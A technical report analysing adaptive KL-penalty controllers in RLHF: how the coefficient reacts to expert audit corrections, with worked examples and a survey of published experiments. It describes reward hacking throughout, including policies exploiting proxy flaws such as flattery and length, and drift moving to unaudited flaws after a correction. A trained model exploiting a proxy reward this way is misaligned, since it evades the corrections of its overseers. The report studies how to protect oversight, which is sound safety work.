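Let f be any score of an output, such as its length, its politeness or the size of the expert's correction. Assume that under the reference policy, f and the total reward r are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of the two follows a bell curve. Let r have standard deviation σ and mean zero. Shifting the mean to zero doesn't change the policy.

For a normal distribution, log E_ρ[exp(r/β)] equals σ²/(2β²), so g(β) = βT + σ²/(2β). This is smallest when

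KL = σ²/(2β²) = T, or β = σ/√(2T)

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that for any distribution, the average of f shifts by its covariance, under the reference policy, with exp(r/β)/Z. In the jointly normal case this simplifies to Cov(f, r)/β. Substituting the settled β gives

shift in f = √(2T) × (standard deviation of f) × (correlation of f with r)

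A feature's shift no longer depends on the scale of the reward. At a target of 6 nats, √(2T) is 3.46, so a feature perfectly correlated with the reward moves by 3.46 of its own standard deviations, and an uncorrelated one doesn't move. If the reward is a weighted sum of independent features, the squares of their shifts, measured in standard deviations, add up to 2T, which is 12 here. A correction can change the direction in which the policy moves away from the reference, but not how far it moves.

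The examples below use a target of 6 nats and a proxy reward with a variance of 1. Ziegler and colleagues used the same values to train a model to write vivid descriptions, but used a target of 10 nats for positive sentiment. Before any correction, β settles at 1/3.46 = 0.289 and the average proxy reward is 3.46 above the reference policy's. Each example compares the controller with a β fixed at 0.289.

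### Three corrections

Suppose the expert scores accuracy, which the proxy ignores, and the resulting correction is unrelated to the proxy, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of the total reward rises to 1.25 and β settles at 0.323. Training raises the average correction by 0.25/0.323 = 0.77. If β were fixed at 0.289, the average correction would rise by 0.87 and the KL would reach 7.5 nats.

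The controller therefore removes about 11% of the correction's effect. It removes the same share of the proxy's gain, which falls from 3.46 to 3.10, so the correction loses nothing relative to the proxy. The damping grows with the size of the correction. When the correction has a standard deviation of 3, it moves by 3.3 standard deviations under the controller and by 10.4 at the fixed β. But the fixed β would let the KL reach 60 nats, and text that far from the reference might no longer be coherent.

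Suppose the expert finds that the proxy exaggerates every difference by a factor of two, so the correction is minus half the proxy reward. At the fixed β, the correction would cut the gain in proxy reward from 3.46 to 1.73. With the controller, β falls to 0.144 and the gain stays at 3.46, so the correction has no effect.

The same happens for any correction that removes a constant fraction of the proxy, even 99%. If it removes 101%, the total reward changes sign, and the settled policy moves 3.46 standard deviations in the opposite direction. At the fixed β, the gain would shrink smoothly to zero as the fraction removed rose to 100%, then become slightly negative at 101%.

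Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the KL target. If text starts to degrade beyond 6 nats, the policy should use all 6 whatever the scale of the rewards, and the controller correctly keeps KL at the target after the halving. If the KL penalty is instead set by how much we trust the reward, learning that the proxy's differences are worth half as much should reduce drift, and the controller prevents that.

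Suppose the proxy rewards flattery and length equally, and that the two are independent and each account for half of the variance. Each contributes 1.73 to the gain in proxy reward. The expert then cancels the reward for flattery. Flattery returns to the reference policy's level, as the expert intended, but β falls to 0.204 and the contribution from length rises to 2.45. If β were fixed instead, the contribution from length would stay at 1.73 and the KL would fall to 3 nats.

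The policy's average output was longer than all but about one in 140 of the reference policy's outputs before the correction, and is longer than all but one in 3,800 after it. Nobody changed the reward for length, and the expert may never have looked at it.

This hurts if length is a second flaw and helps if the remaining feature is a real sign of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy's error is light-tailed, unlike in the heavy-tailed case described earlier, loosening the KL penalty can raise the optimal policy's true quality arbitrarily high. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the proxy's error enters the optimal policy as a factor of exp(error/β), so an output that the proxy overrates by one point is too likely, relative to correctly rated outputs, by a factor of about 32 at β = 0.289 and about 134 at β = 0.204.

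The size of the effect depends on how much of the reward the expert cancels. If the proxy rewards 20 independent features equally and the expert cancels the reward for one, the push on each of the others rises by less than 3%.

The target applies to the KL averaged over all prompts, so divergence freed on one topic can also move to another. Suppose half the prompts are medical, the proxy reward has a variance of 1 on every prompt, and the expert cancels the proxy on the medical ones. The KL on medical prompts then falls to zero. The controller keeps the average at 6 nats, so the KL on the other prompts rises from 6 to 12 nats and their gain in proxy reward rises from 3.46 to 4.90.

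### When β rises and when it falls

The controller multiplies every shift that the fixed β would produce by the old β divided by the new one. In the normal model, this ratio equals the old standard deviation of the total reward divided by the new one. So the controller damps any correction that increases the variance of the total reward under the reference policy. If a correction lowers that variance, the controller strengthens the effect of whatever reward is left.

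Let s be the correction's standard deviation as a fraction of the proxy's. The variance falls only if the correlation between the correction and the proxy is below −s/2, so a larger correction needs a stronger negative correlation.

The next table shows how much each feature contributes to the average proxy reward, compared with the reference policy, for different expert verdicts on flattery.

| The expert's verdict on flattery | Settled β | Flattery, controller | Flattery, fixed β | Length, controller | Length, fixed β |
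|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deserves its full reward | 0.289 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| deserves half | 0.228 | 1.10 | 0.87 | 2.19 | 1.73 |
| deserves nothing | 0.204 | 0 | 0 | 2.45 | 1.73 |
| deserves an equal penalty | 0.289 | −1.73 | −1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| deserves twice that penalty | 0.456 | −2.19 | −3.46 | 1.10 | 1.73 |

When the expert halves the reward for flattery, the controller weakens the correction and strengthens the push on length. Flattery falls by 37%, instead of the 50% it would fall with β fixed. Replacing the reward with a penalty of equal size leaves β unchanged, because moving flattery down by a given amount takes as much divergence as moving it up. A penalty twice that size takes more divergence, so β rises and reduces the shifts in both features.

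### Rewards that don't follow a bell curve

A correction that halves the proxy has no effect under any reward distribution, because scale invariance doesn't depend on the normal assumption. The other two results also hold in direction more generally, but the sizes of the shifts depend on the shape of the distribution. If the reward is a sum of functions of features that are independent under the reference policy, the KL of the optimal policy is the sum of a separate KL for each feature. Adding an unrelated correction adds a term, so β has to rise to keep the total at T. Cancelling a feature removes its term, so β has to fall.

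However, the equal penalty leaves β unchanged only if the feature is symmetric, and rare flaws are not symmetric. The earlier flaw, which the reference produces 0.1% of the time and the policy 30% of the time, accounts for 1.46 of the 6 nats. Suppressing it completely uses only 0.001 nats, however severe the penalty, so nearly all of the 1.46 nats becomes available for the rest of the reward. If the rest is normally distributed and independent of the flaw, its gain rises from √(2 × 4.54) = 3.01 standard deviations to 3.46, an increase of 15%. With a fixed β, the gain would stay at 3.01.

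Rewarding a rare good answer has the opposite effect. If the reference model produces it 0.1% of the time and the policy settles at 50%, that answer uses 2.76 nats of the KL target, leaving 3.24 nats for the rest of the reward. The gain in the rest of the reward then falls from 3.46 to 2.55 standard deviations.

Mroueh proves that if a reward has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's under the reference policy, no policy can raise the reward's average by more than √(2σ² × KL). The proof works for any score, so at 6 nats no training method can shift the average of a correction with such tails by more than 3.46 standard deviations. If the tails are between those of a normal and an exponential distribution, the bound gains a term proportional to the KL, which allows larger shifts.

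The evidence about reward tails doesn't extend far enough to answer this question. Kwa and colleagues examined the rewards of 16,000 texts, of which only about one could be expected to score more than 3.8 standard deviations above the mean. In the normal model, about a third of the settled policy's outputs at a KL of 6 nats score higher than that.

The normal model's predictions become even less plausible at smaller coefficients. For their summarisation runs, Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. With a proxy variance of 1, the model predicts KLs of 50 and 556 nats, and average rewards 10 and 33 standard deviations above the reference policy's. The predicted rewards are especially implausible, so either the normal approximation must fail well before that point or the runs must have ended far from the optimum.

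Pass-or-fail rewards also depart from the model because they limit the optimal policy's KL. If 10% of the reference policy's outputs pass, that KL can't exceed ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats at any β, so a target of 6 is out of reach and β keeps falling. A real network may then reach the target anyway by producing less varied outputs. Dymetman shows this loss of variety in a toy model with 27 possible sequences, nine of which pass, and a policy too simple to represent the right mixture of the nine. The trained policy put 97% of its probability on three passing sequences at β = 0.2 and on just one at β = 0.1.

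### Runs that stop before settling

Trained policies often fall short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested a model of 124 million parameters with a known sentiment reward. After two million outputs, the policy's reward was significantly below the best possible at the same KL, but more training largely closed the gap.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO with the theoretical maximum reward at each KL on summarisation and safety, using models with one billion and seven billion parameters. Even after an extensive search for good settings, both algorithms stayed well below the maximum at every KL tested, while picking the best of many samples came close to it. The researchers suspect a structural weakness in current reinforcement learning methods, though the earlier result suggests that short training may explain part of the gap.

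The exact shifts above are therefore optimistic for a real run. The rule for β is more robust because it only requires KL to fall when β rises, whether or not the policy is optimal. Even if part of the policy's 6 nats comes from changes that don't increase reward, the total is still fixed, and a correction that frees some of it still lowers β.

The time left for β to adjust matters more. In the flattery example, β has to fall by 29% when the expert cancels the reward. With the default settings of TRL 0.11.4 and batches of 128, this takes at least 135 batches. If an audit finds a flaw 50 batches before the end, β can fall by at most 12%, so the result is close to what a fixed β would give. With the original gain of 0.1, a 29% fall takes only 18 batches, so β would adjust with most of those 50 batches still to run.

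### Spikes instead of averages

The derivation uses the expert's average correction, while real audits apply it in rare spikes. Since the policy can't predict the audits, the optimal policy depends only on each output's expected reward, and the σ in the formulas is the spread of those expected rewards across outputs. In the earlier example, audit spikes raised the standard deviation of the training rewards from 1 to about 2.4. The settled β would not rise by the same factor, because most of the spread in training rewards comes from the random choice of which outputs to audit.

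This holds only if the spikes reach the policy undistorted. In the earlier example, only 17% of the correction remained after whitening. As a rough illustration, if whitening had the same effect on the reward for flattery, flattery would fall by 17% at a fixed β. With the controller, it would fall by about 10%, and length would rise by about 9%.

If reward spikes keep β fluctuating, the values above are averages, and the policy may be some distance from them at any given moment.

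### When a fixed β fails

In the normal model with a fixed β, adding a correction shifts each feature by its covariance with the correction, divided by β, regardless of what else is in the reward. But this depends on the rewards keeping their scale. If they double, the KL rises from 6 to 24 nats, and if they halve, it falls to 1.5.

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* adjusts the weight automatically because the size of the rewards differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. A fixed weight therefore needs tuning for each task and may still not suit the whole run. In RLHF, the reward model can change as well. When Ziegler and colleagues collected human labels during training, they retrained the reward model 19 times within a run and normalised its scores to keep the scale consistent.

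Audits can change the reward scale if the program divides rewards by their running standard deviation. With the earlier factor of 2.4 and a fixed β, the KL would fall from 6 nats to about 1, and the policy would lose most of what it had learned from the proxy, good or bad. The controller would lower β by the same factor and leave the policy unchanged.

A fixed β is also hard to choose. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues call it a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning" in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. Dymetman calculates that for 90% of outputs to pass a check, β should be 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. A KL target has the same problem, because reaching 90% takes 1.76 nats in the first case and 0.37 in the second.

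Fixing β does not guarantee that the size of a correction affects training. If the program normalises the total reward, including the correction, to a variance of 1 on the reference policy's outputs, then before training starts the normalisation cancels a correction that halves the proxy. A fixed β preserves the correction's size only if the program sets the scale from the proxy alone and then adds the correction in the same units.

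## What have experiments with KL targets and KL penalties shown?

Experiments have shown that a KL penalty keeps a language model's text readable and that tighter KL targets reduce reward. They have not shown that a penalty improves true quality at a given KL. No published experiment appears to have combined an adaptive coefficient with rare, very large expert rewards, so the evidence on spikes is indirect. Figures without a named source are calculations from the published numbers.

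### Training with no penalty

Without a KL penalty, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy on a known reward, the score of a classifier that rates text as positive or negative. The policy reached a mean score of about +8, which corresponds to a 99.97% chance of being positive. But it gave three unrelated story openings the same continuation, including the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Adding a bonus for randomness, with a target entropy of 30 nats, changed the words, but the text was still gibberish.

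Ramamurthy and colleagues saw a milder failure when they trained a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters to continue film reviews positively. Without the KL penalty, the model added stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review had said.

Neither failure required a reward spike. Both matter for audits because an adaptive controller can bring a run close to the same state if β keeps falling, which happens when the KL target is unreachable or the KL reading stays negative.

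Ziegler and colleagues describe a bug that shows a KL penalty can't stop a model from optimising the wrong reward. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model optimised for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. Because labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. If an expert's score entered the reward with the wrong sign, a KL penalty could likewise keep the text fluent while the policy learned to produce what the expert rated poorly.

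### Holding the KL at a target

Ziegler and colleagues used the controller to hold a 124-million-parameter model at a KL of 8 nats, with five random seeds per setting. Some runs used the sentiment classifier's score directly as the reward. In others, a simulated labeler always chose the continuation with the highest score, and a reward model was trained on those choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the resulting policies did nearly as well as those trained directly on the classifier's score.

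Their plot of reward against KL also confirmed that policies which drifted further earned more reward and wrote less natural text.

These runs had clean, smooth rewards. The human-labelled runs with adaptive β, at targets of 6 and 10 nats, were slightly more like an audit. Their labels were noisy, but a reward model smoothed out the noise before it reached the policy. Ziegler and colleagues also gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. That is about one standard deviation below the average reward, whereas the audited reward in the running example is −99. The penalty also applied to every such continuation, so it was neither rare nor random.

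Labelers preferred models trained with a KL target to the original model in 88% of comparisons for sentiment and 86% for vivid description. However, one description model trained on 2,500 labels performed poorly despite the KL target, and the researchers blamed randomness in the reinforcement learning.

Ramamurthy and colleagues provide the most direct test of different targets. They trained the film-review model with adaptive β at three targets and also without a KL penalty, using five seeds for each setting. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a language model, so lower values suggest more natural text. They calculate KL per token, and the second column converts this to the total for a 48-token continuation.

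| KL target per token | Nats per continuation | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Word pairs that occur only once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model, untrained | 0 | 0.489 | 32.2 | 47,620 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 48,380 |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 46,336 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 45,158 |
| no limit | – | 0.838 | 41.9 | 31,181 |

Doubling the target from 0.05 to 0.1 hardly changed the sentiment score, while removing the limit raised it sharply but eliminated much of the variety. The score also varied less across seeds under a target, with a standard deviation of 0.012 at a target of 0.1 and 0.061 without a limit. This fits the controller's original purpose of making runs comparable, but the study has no runs with a fixed β, so a constant penalty might have had the same effect.

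The runs were too short to show the swings in β that the earlier model predicts. Each run had 50 policy updates, but the predicted swings have a period of about 70 batches at the gain given in the paper, 0.2, which is twice the value in the published code. β started at 0.1 and must have stayed between 0.013 and 0.71.

If a training step is one token, as the paper's formulation implies, each update used about 27 continuations. Assuming normally distributed log-ratios, the KL estimate then had a standard error of 12% to 28% of the target, so noise alone would often have pushed the controller's error term to its 20% limit. An expert auditing 1% of outputs would have read about 13 continuations in the whole run. Generation used top-k sampling and a minimum length, both of which can make the KL estimate too low.

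Two other results from Ramamurthy and colleagues bear on what happens when β rises after a spike:

- On two tasks that the pretrained model did badly, writing a sentence from given concepts and describing a table, the KL penalty pushed the policy towards nonsense, and it learned to repeat parts of its input. Using a model already trained on the task as the reference reduced the problem. A higher β after a spike is therefore helpful only if the reference is worth returning to.
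- Giving every token the full final reward, instead of shrinking it by 5% per token back from the end, raised perplexity from 33.5 to 41.0. An expert's correction spread evenly over a long answer reaches the early mistakes, but this result suggests that it could also make the text less natural.

The full results of the robotics benchmark by Schulman and colleagues, whose controller limits the change in each update, show how much the setting mattered within each method:

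| Restraint on the update | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | −0.39 |
| clipping | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| adaptive β | targets of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| fixed β | 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

The best adaptive and best fixed penalties differed by only 0.02, which is weak evidence for either, given three runs per task and no error bars. Using some restraint mattered far more than which kind, although a single task, a simulated running robot, greatly lowered the score for training without restraint.

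Schulman and colleagues also report that the KL of an update was occasionally far from the target, but that this was rare and β quickly adjusted. This is the closest these studies come to reporting how a KL controller responds to a disturbance, but the result doesn't carry over to the RLHF controller, which adjusts β far more slowly. Clipping later became the usual way to limit each update, and the adaptive coefficient remained in use mainly to control drift from the reference policy.

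### True quality at a given KL

In the sentiment experiments, the classifier's score was both the training reward and the goal. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a proxy reward and the true reward separately. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels, and trained policies on the smaller models' scores.

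The true reward, as measured by the large model, rose at first and then fell as the policy drifted. Writing d for the square root of the KL, they found that this curve fits the results of reinforcement learning:

true reward = d × (a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where ln d = a/b − 1 and is quite flat near the top. The policy keeps 98% of the maximum gain at a KL 50% above the peak, 92% at twice the peak KL, and 95% at half the peak KL. The gain falls to zero only at 7.4 times the peak KL.

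If the KL target is near the peak of the true reward, a spike that lifts the KL from 6 to 9 nats for a few dozen batches should reduce the true reward only slightly. This assumes that the extra drift follows the path of ordinary training, but a spike may push the policy off that path. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase the KL without improving either the proxy or the true reward, and that tiny, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL.

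They then varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, a penalty raised the proxy reward but made no measurable difference to the true reward. The penalty only made the true reward level off sooner, as stopping training early would. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They compared fixed penalty weights and did not test a weight that changes during a run.

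If the result holds for an adaptive β, the controller can choose a point on the curve but can't raise the curve itself. A better reward can raise it. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a run into k equal stages, with new labels and a retrained reward model between stages, adds b × d × ln k to the final true reward. With two stages, the gain at the original peak KL would be 69% larger. They derived this from the fitted curve, assuming that a and b stay constant and that the distances from each stage add up, and did not test it. The calculation also concerns labels used to train a reward model, so it supports expert feedback in general more than audited rewards.

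*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the work to methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence when GPT-4's judgments replaced the true reward.

In that study, adding a term to penalise excessive length, a known flaw, changed the relation between KL and quality, but it did not stop over-optimisation and may have worsened it. This resembles the earlier calculation in which an expert cancels the reward for flattery and the policy pursues length instead. The resemblance is only suggestive, since these methods involve neither a controller nor reward spikes.

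In the experiments, smaller models and models with a smaller KL budget also relied more on simple features such as length. Lowering the KL target may therefore remove subtler improvements while leaving the crudest shortcuts in place.

### Whether one target suits every model

A KL target is useful across projects only if similar KL values correspond to similar results. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, found signs that they don't. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the summaries with human ones. Some runs had a KL penalty with a fixed β of 0.05. Others replaced it with an entropy bonus, which did not penalise the policy for moving away from the reference.

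In the entropy runs with low learning rates, the 1B and 6.9B models trained stably while their KL rose steadily. The 2.8B model reached similar KL values but over-optimised severely and ended no better than before reinforcement learning. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the safe amount of KL depends on the model.

This is a reason to be careful about copying targets, but not strong evidence that a controller's target would fail in the same way. Each setting had one seed, and the researchers acknowledge that chance could partly explain why only the middle size failed. The KL in those runs was also a by-product of training, whereas a controller would have changed β in response to it. The runs with a KL penalty stayed stable, even at a learning rate ten times as high.

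Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, trained against the same reward model, reached their best true reward at almost the same KL. The quality of the reward model mattered more. In their fitted curves, larger reward models moved the peak to a higher KL. If audits make the reward more accurate, a KL target chosen before the audits may therefore be too low, and the controller would keep enforcing it.

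The entropy runs also show that clipping is a limited substitute for a reference penalty. Çağatan and Akgün narrowed the clipping range for the 2.8B model from the usual 0.2 to 0.0001, but the distance between successive policies still kept growing until the model over-optimised. Unlike a KL penalty, an entropy bonus does not pull a drifting policy back, because the bonus grows as the policy makes its own outputs less likely.

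### Rare bad outputs

Audits are most valuable for finding rare, serious flaws, which average reward does little to reveal. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) measured such flaws directly in a small experiment. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to complete "This man is a" with two tokens. A toxicity classifier provided the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the total probability of a bad one instead of estimating it from samples.

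Standard reinforcement learning, including PPO, cut the probability of bad outputs quickly at first and then made little further progress. This is because training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the policy generates it, so direct corrections become less frequent as bad outputs become rare.

Random auditing makes this problem worse, because a flaw is corrected only if the policy generates it and the expert happens to audit that output. A flaw that remains in 0.01% of outputs would appear about 200 times in two million outputs, the number in Ziegler and colleagues' runs. At an audit rate of 1%, the expert would see it about twice. Each correction would be a hundred times larger to compensate, but any clipping or whitening would shrink it.

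Zhao and colleagues' solution is to train a second model to generate low-reward outputs. The main policy trains on its own samples as usual, and also lowers the probability of the second model's samples. In the main comparison, this method made half as many updates to allow for its extra sampling, but it kept reducing the probability of bad outputs to a much lower final level, with nearly identical average reward. When the reward included a KL penalty, the method also achieved a better trade-off between average return and bad outputs than the standard baselines.

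The formula for the optimal policy shows why the penalty affects this trade-off. If a flawed output and a sound one are equally likely under the reference, but the flawed one earns one point less reward, the optimal policy makes the flawed one 3% as likely as the sound one at β = 0.289. If β is 54% higher, as in the earlier simulated spike, the flawed one is 11% as likely. The policy may not reach that level during a temporary rise in β, but a lasting rise would keep it closer to the reference and so leave more of the flaw in place. Zhao and colleagues' toy experiment supports the account of why rare flaws persist, but it does not test this effect of a changing β.

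### Traces of β and the missing experiment

A record of β through a run would show whether it swings after a disturbance, but the published learning curves from Ziegler and colleagues and from Ramamurthy and colleagues show rewards and text quality, not β. Public training logs from openrlbenchmark, a project that collects reinforcement learning runs, do record β, but no one appears to have published an analysis of how it responds to unusual rewards. Even a clear record from an ordinary run would mostly show β falling at first and later adjusting to a smooth reward.

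Existing studies each cover only part of the needed experiment. Li et al. trained with randomly audited, inverse-weighted rewards, but their arithmetic runs had no KL penalty. Ziegler et al. and Ramamurthy et al. used the adaptive controller, but they scored every output and did not use weighted audits. Hollinsworth et al. set β with a PID controller, but they studied lie-detector oversight rather than rare audited rewards.

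Nobody appears to have published a comparison of fixed and adaptive β under the same audits. The size and duration of the swings after a spike therefore remain predictions, as does the claim that a successful correction can lower β and make the policy exploit other errors in the proxy more.

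## Which changes to the controller or the penalty protect expert corrections?

Whitening can remove most of a large correction before the policy moves. The coefficient β then overshoots, and a fixed KL target lets the policy use any freed divergence to pursue whatever else the proxy rewards. No single change fixes all three problems. The published methods below were designed for other purposes, and none of their experiments used random expert audits. Figures without a named source are calculations, and those about swings in β use the earlier model with η = 2 and τ = 50.

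### Adding terms to the controller

The usual remedy for overshoot is the one Stooke and colleagues used on their robots, a controller with more than one term. Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, applies it to β while training an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and videos by calling tools such as zoom and text recognition. After each optimiser step, the program sets

β_new = β_old × (1 + 0.30e + 0.05I + 0.10Δe)

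Here e is the relative error, Δe is its change since the last step, and I is the running sum of errors, limited to ±5. The program smooths the KL readings first and keeps β between 0.001 and 100. The target is 0.15 nats per token, inside a "corridor" from 0.10 to 0.20.

Zhou calls the three terms proportional, integral and derivative, but the rule multiplies β at each update, so their effects accumulate. The 0.30 term therefore acts as integral control, as in the rule of Ziegler and colleagues. The 0.10 term responds to changes in e, which add up to e itself, so it provides the damping that Stooke and colleagues got from their proportional term. The 0.05 term becomes a sum of sums, which reacts even later than ordinary integral control.

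In the earlier model, this last term is a liability. Calling the three gains K_p, K_i and K_d, the swings die out only if

τ < (K_p/K_i) × (1 + ηK_d)

With Zhou's gains, the limit is 7.2 batches. In a loop as slow as the assumed 50 batches, the swings would grow until the cap on I contained them. Without the 0.05 term, the swings would always die out in this model, but a damping gain of 0.10 would hardly speed that up. If K_p is the original 0.1, K_d must be about 1.1 to raise the damping ratio from 0.16 to 0.5. After a spike that lifts the KL from 6 to 9 nats, and with no clip on the error, the KL then falls to a low of 5.3 nats instead of 4.6. However, β jumps by about 55% as soon as the spike reaches the controller.

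Zhou chose the three-term rule's gains to keep overshoot below 10% and reports that the rule settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional one, but gives no side-by-side comparison. During training on unlabelled test questions, the median KL was about 0.16 and the 95th percentile about 0.19, while accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.5%. Without KL control, the KL passed 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. These results support using some form of KL control, but they don't show that it has to be the three-term rule. Zhou also warns that the test-time method may oscillate after an abrupt shift, which an audit spike could cause. In the earlier training phase, Zhou caps one of the rewards at the 95th percentile of each batch to avoid rare spikes. The same cap on an audited reward would remove most of the correction.

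### Bounds and smoothing

Bounds on β keep it from growing or shrinking without limit when the KL target is unreachable or the KL estimate is negative. Zhou's floor of 0.001 is too low to protect a correction. If β started at 0.2 and fell by 2% per batch, it would take 262 batches to reach that floor, and the penalty would be negligible long before then.

A higher floor on β also limits how far other flaws can grow. In the earlier flattery example, the contribution from length rises from 1.73 to 2.45 because β falls to 0.204. With a floor of 0.26, that contribution would rise only to 1.92, and the KL would settle at 3.7 nats instead of returning to 6. However, the user has to know roughly what β should be to set the floor, and a controller was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

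Zhou's version of smoothing gives each new reading a weight of 10%, which cuts independent noise by 77% but delays the response by about nine batches on average. It can also let one false reading raise β repeatedly, despite the 20% clip. Suppose the target is 6 nats and every reading matches it except for one false reading of 60. Without smoothing, the original rule raises β by 2%. With smoothing, the average stays more than 20% above the target for 15 batches, and β ends up 62% higher. Clipping each reading before smoothing it keeps the total rise at 2%.

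Another option is to clip each output's log-ratio before averaging. A single output would need a log-ratio of about 13,800 to raise the average of a batch of 256 from 6 to 60 nats. With log-ratios clipped at ±20, that output adds only 0.05 nats to the average. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses this kind of clip inside the penalty. Lowering the clipping limit reduces sampling noise but changes the objective, which introduces an error that more data doesn't remove. Clipping only the KL estimate used by the controller would leave the objective unchanged.

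### Responding to the size of the drift

Gao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *PowerGenie*, use a rule without the 20% clip:

β_new = β_old × exp(α(KL − T))

The controller uses α = 0.1 and T = 0.1, starts β at 0.01 and keeps it between 0.0001 and 10. Equal errors in opposite directions now cancel exactly, and a large drift produces a large change in β.

Gao, Zou and colleagues measure the error in nats rather than as a fraction of the target, so their settings don't transfer to a different target. The equivalent of the original gain K is αT, which is 0.01 at their target but would be 0.6 at a target of 6 nats, above the 0.5 at which the model's swings start to grow. At that target, a reading of 7.5 nats would raise β by 16%, and a reading of 60 nats would multiply it by about 220. For an expert's correction, this is worse than the clipped rule unless the readings are very reliable. Outliers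 are less of a risk in their own setup because their formula sums over all possible next tokens instead of using only the sampled one.

They used the rule only in a PPO baseline for a 10-million-parameter model that designs power converters, not in their own evolutionary method. After supervised training, PPO raised the best design's score from 0.263 to 0.284, while the share of working designs fell from 40.2% to 39%. They did not compare the rule with a fixed β.

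In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) divide the penalty coefficient by a percentile of the current absolute log-ratios, so it falls as the policy drifts, whereas the rule of Ziegler and colleagues would raise it. If every log-ratio doubles, the coefficient halves at once. The penalty still doubles because it uses the squared log-ratio, but the pull on each output towards the reference stays the same, whereas it would double with a fixed coefficient.

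This rule would not hold back a correction that moves the policy far, but it would also do little to bring back a policy that a reward spike had pushed off course. A single extreme output hardly affects the rule, as long as the percentile is not too close to the top.

The experiment can't show whether the rule helps. Sahoo and colleagues first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on preference pairs with β at 0.310, 1.000 or 2.379, then continued training it against three small reward models. Their measure of reward hacking rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. The same β also scales the penalty in the second stage, so its effects in the two stages can't be separated. The researchers also never varied the rule. Their measure excludes negative gaps between proxy and true performance, though the gap reached about −3 million in the low-β run.

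### Pausing the controller

A simple alternative is to hold β constant while the policy adjusts to a correction. This suggestion comes from the earlier model, not a published method. In that model, pausing the controller for 50 batches after the spike that lifts the KL to 9 nats lets the KL fall to 7.0 before the controller restarts. β then peaks 21% above its resting value instead of 54%.

The program must pause the controller only after large corrections. Most batches contain at least one audit, so pausing after every audit would amount to a fixed β. If experts catch a flaw in 12% of batches, even pausing only after caught flaws would leave the controller active in just 3% of batches with a 27-batch pause, and in 53% with a five-batch pause.

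Pausing doesn't prevent the settled effects, because β moves towards the same value once the controller restarts. To prevent them, the user could wait for the KL to stop changing and then make its current value the new target. In the flattery example, the target would fall from 6 to 3 nats and the contribution from length would stay at 1.73. If the expert instead rewarded accuracy, the target would rise to 7.5 nats and the correction would keep its full effect. But changing the target after a damaging spike would accept the drift it caused, so someone should read a sample of outputs first.

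### Fixing β or moving the penalty

A fixed β, now the default in TRL and verl, removes the overshoot and the transfer of divergence to other flaws, but the right value is hard to choose and depends on the scale of the rewards. To choose it, the user can run a controller on the proxy reward alone, average ln β over at least one full swing, and fix β at the corresponding value before the audits begin. In the model, a full swing takes about 310 batches at the gain used in TRL 0.11.4.

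Putting the penalty in the loss protects the penalty from whitening, but not the correction.

The choice of estimator matters here too. If a program differentiates the plain log-ratio on the policy's own samples, the average gradient is zero, because raising the probability of some outputs must lower that of others. Such a penalty adds noise and no restraint. Half the squared log-ratio has the right average gradient on fresh samples:

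∇ ½(log π/ρ)² = log(π/ρ) × ∇ log π

The right-hand side, averaged over the policy's outputs, is the gradient of the KL. The square overstates the KL when log-ratios are large, so a controller would still need to measure the KL with the plain average of the log-ratios. Sahoo and colleagues use a penalty with this squared form.

### Replacing the reference policy

Any penalty for diverging from the original model keeps applying to corrections that the expert has already approved. The rare excellent answer in the earlier example carries a penalty of 2.76 nats for the rest of the run. Replacing the reference with the current policy reduces that penalty to zero.

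Replacing the reference model with the corrected policy can also make a removed flaw harder to relearn. Suppose the original model produces a flaw 0.1% of the time and the corrected policy produces it 0.001% of the time. If the rate rises back to 30%, the KL divergence is 1.46 nats from the original model but 2.84 nats from the corrected policy.

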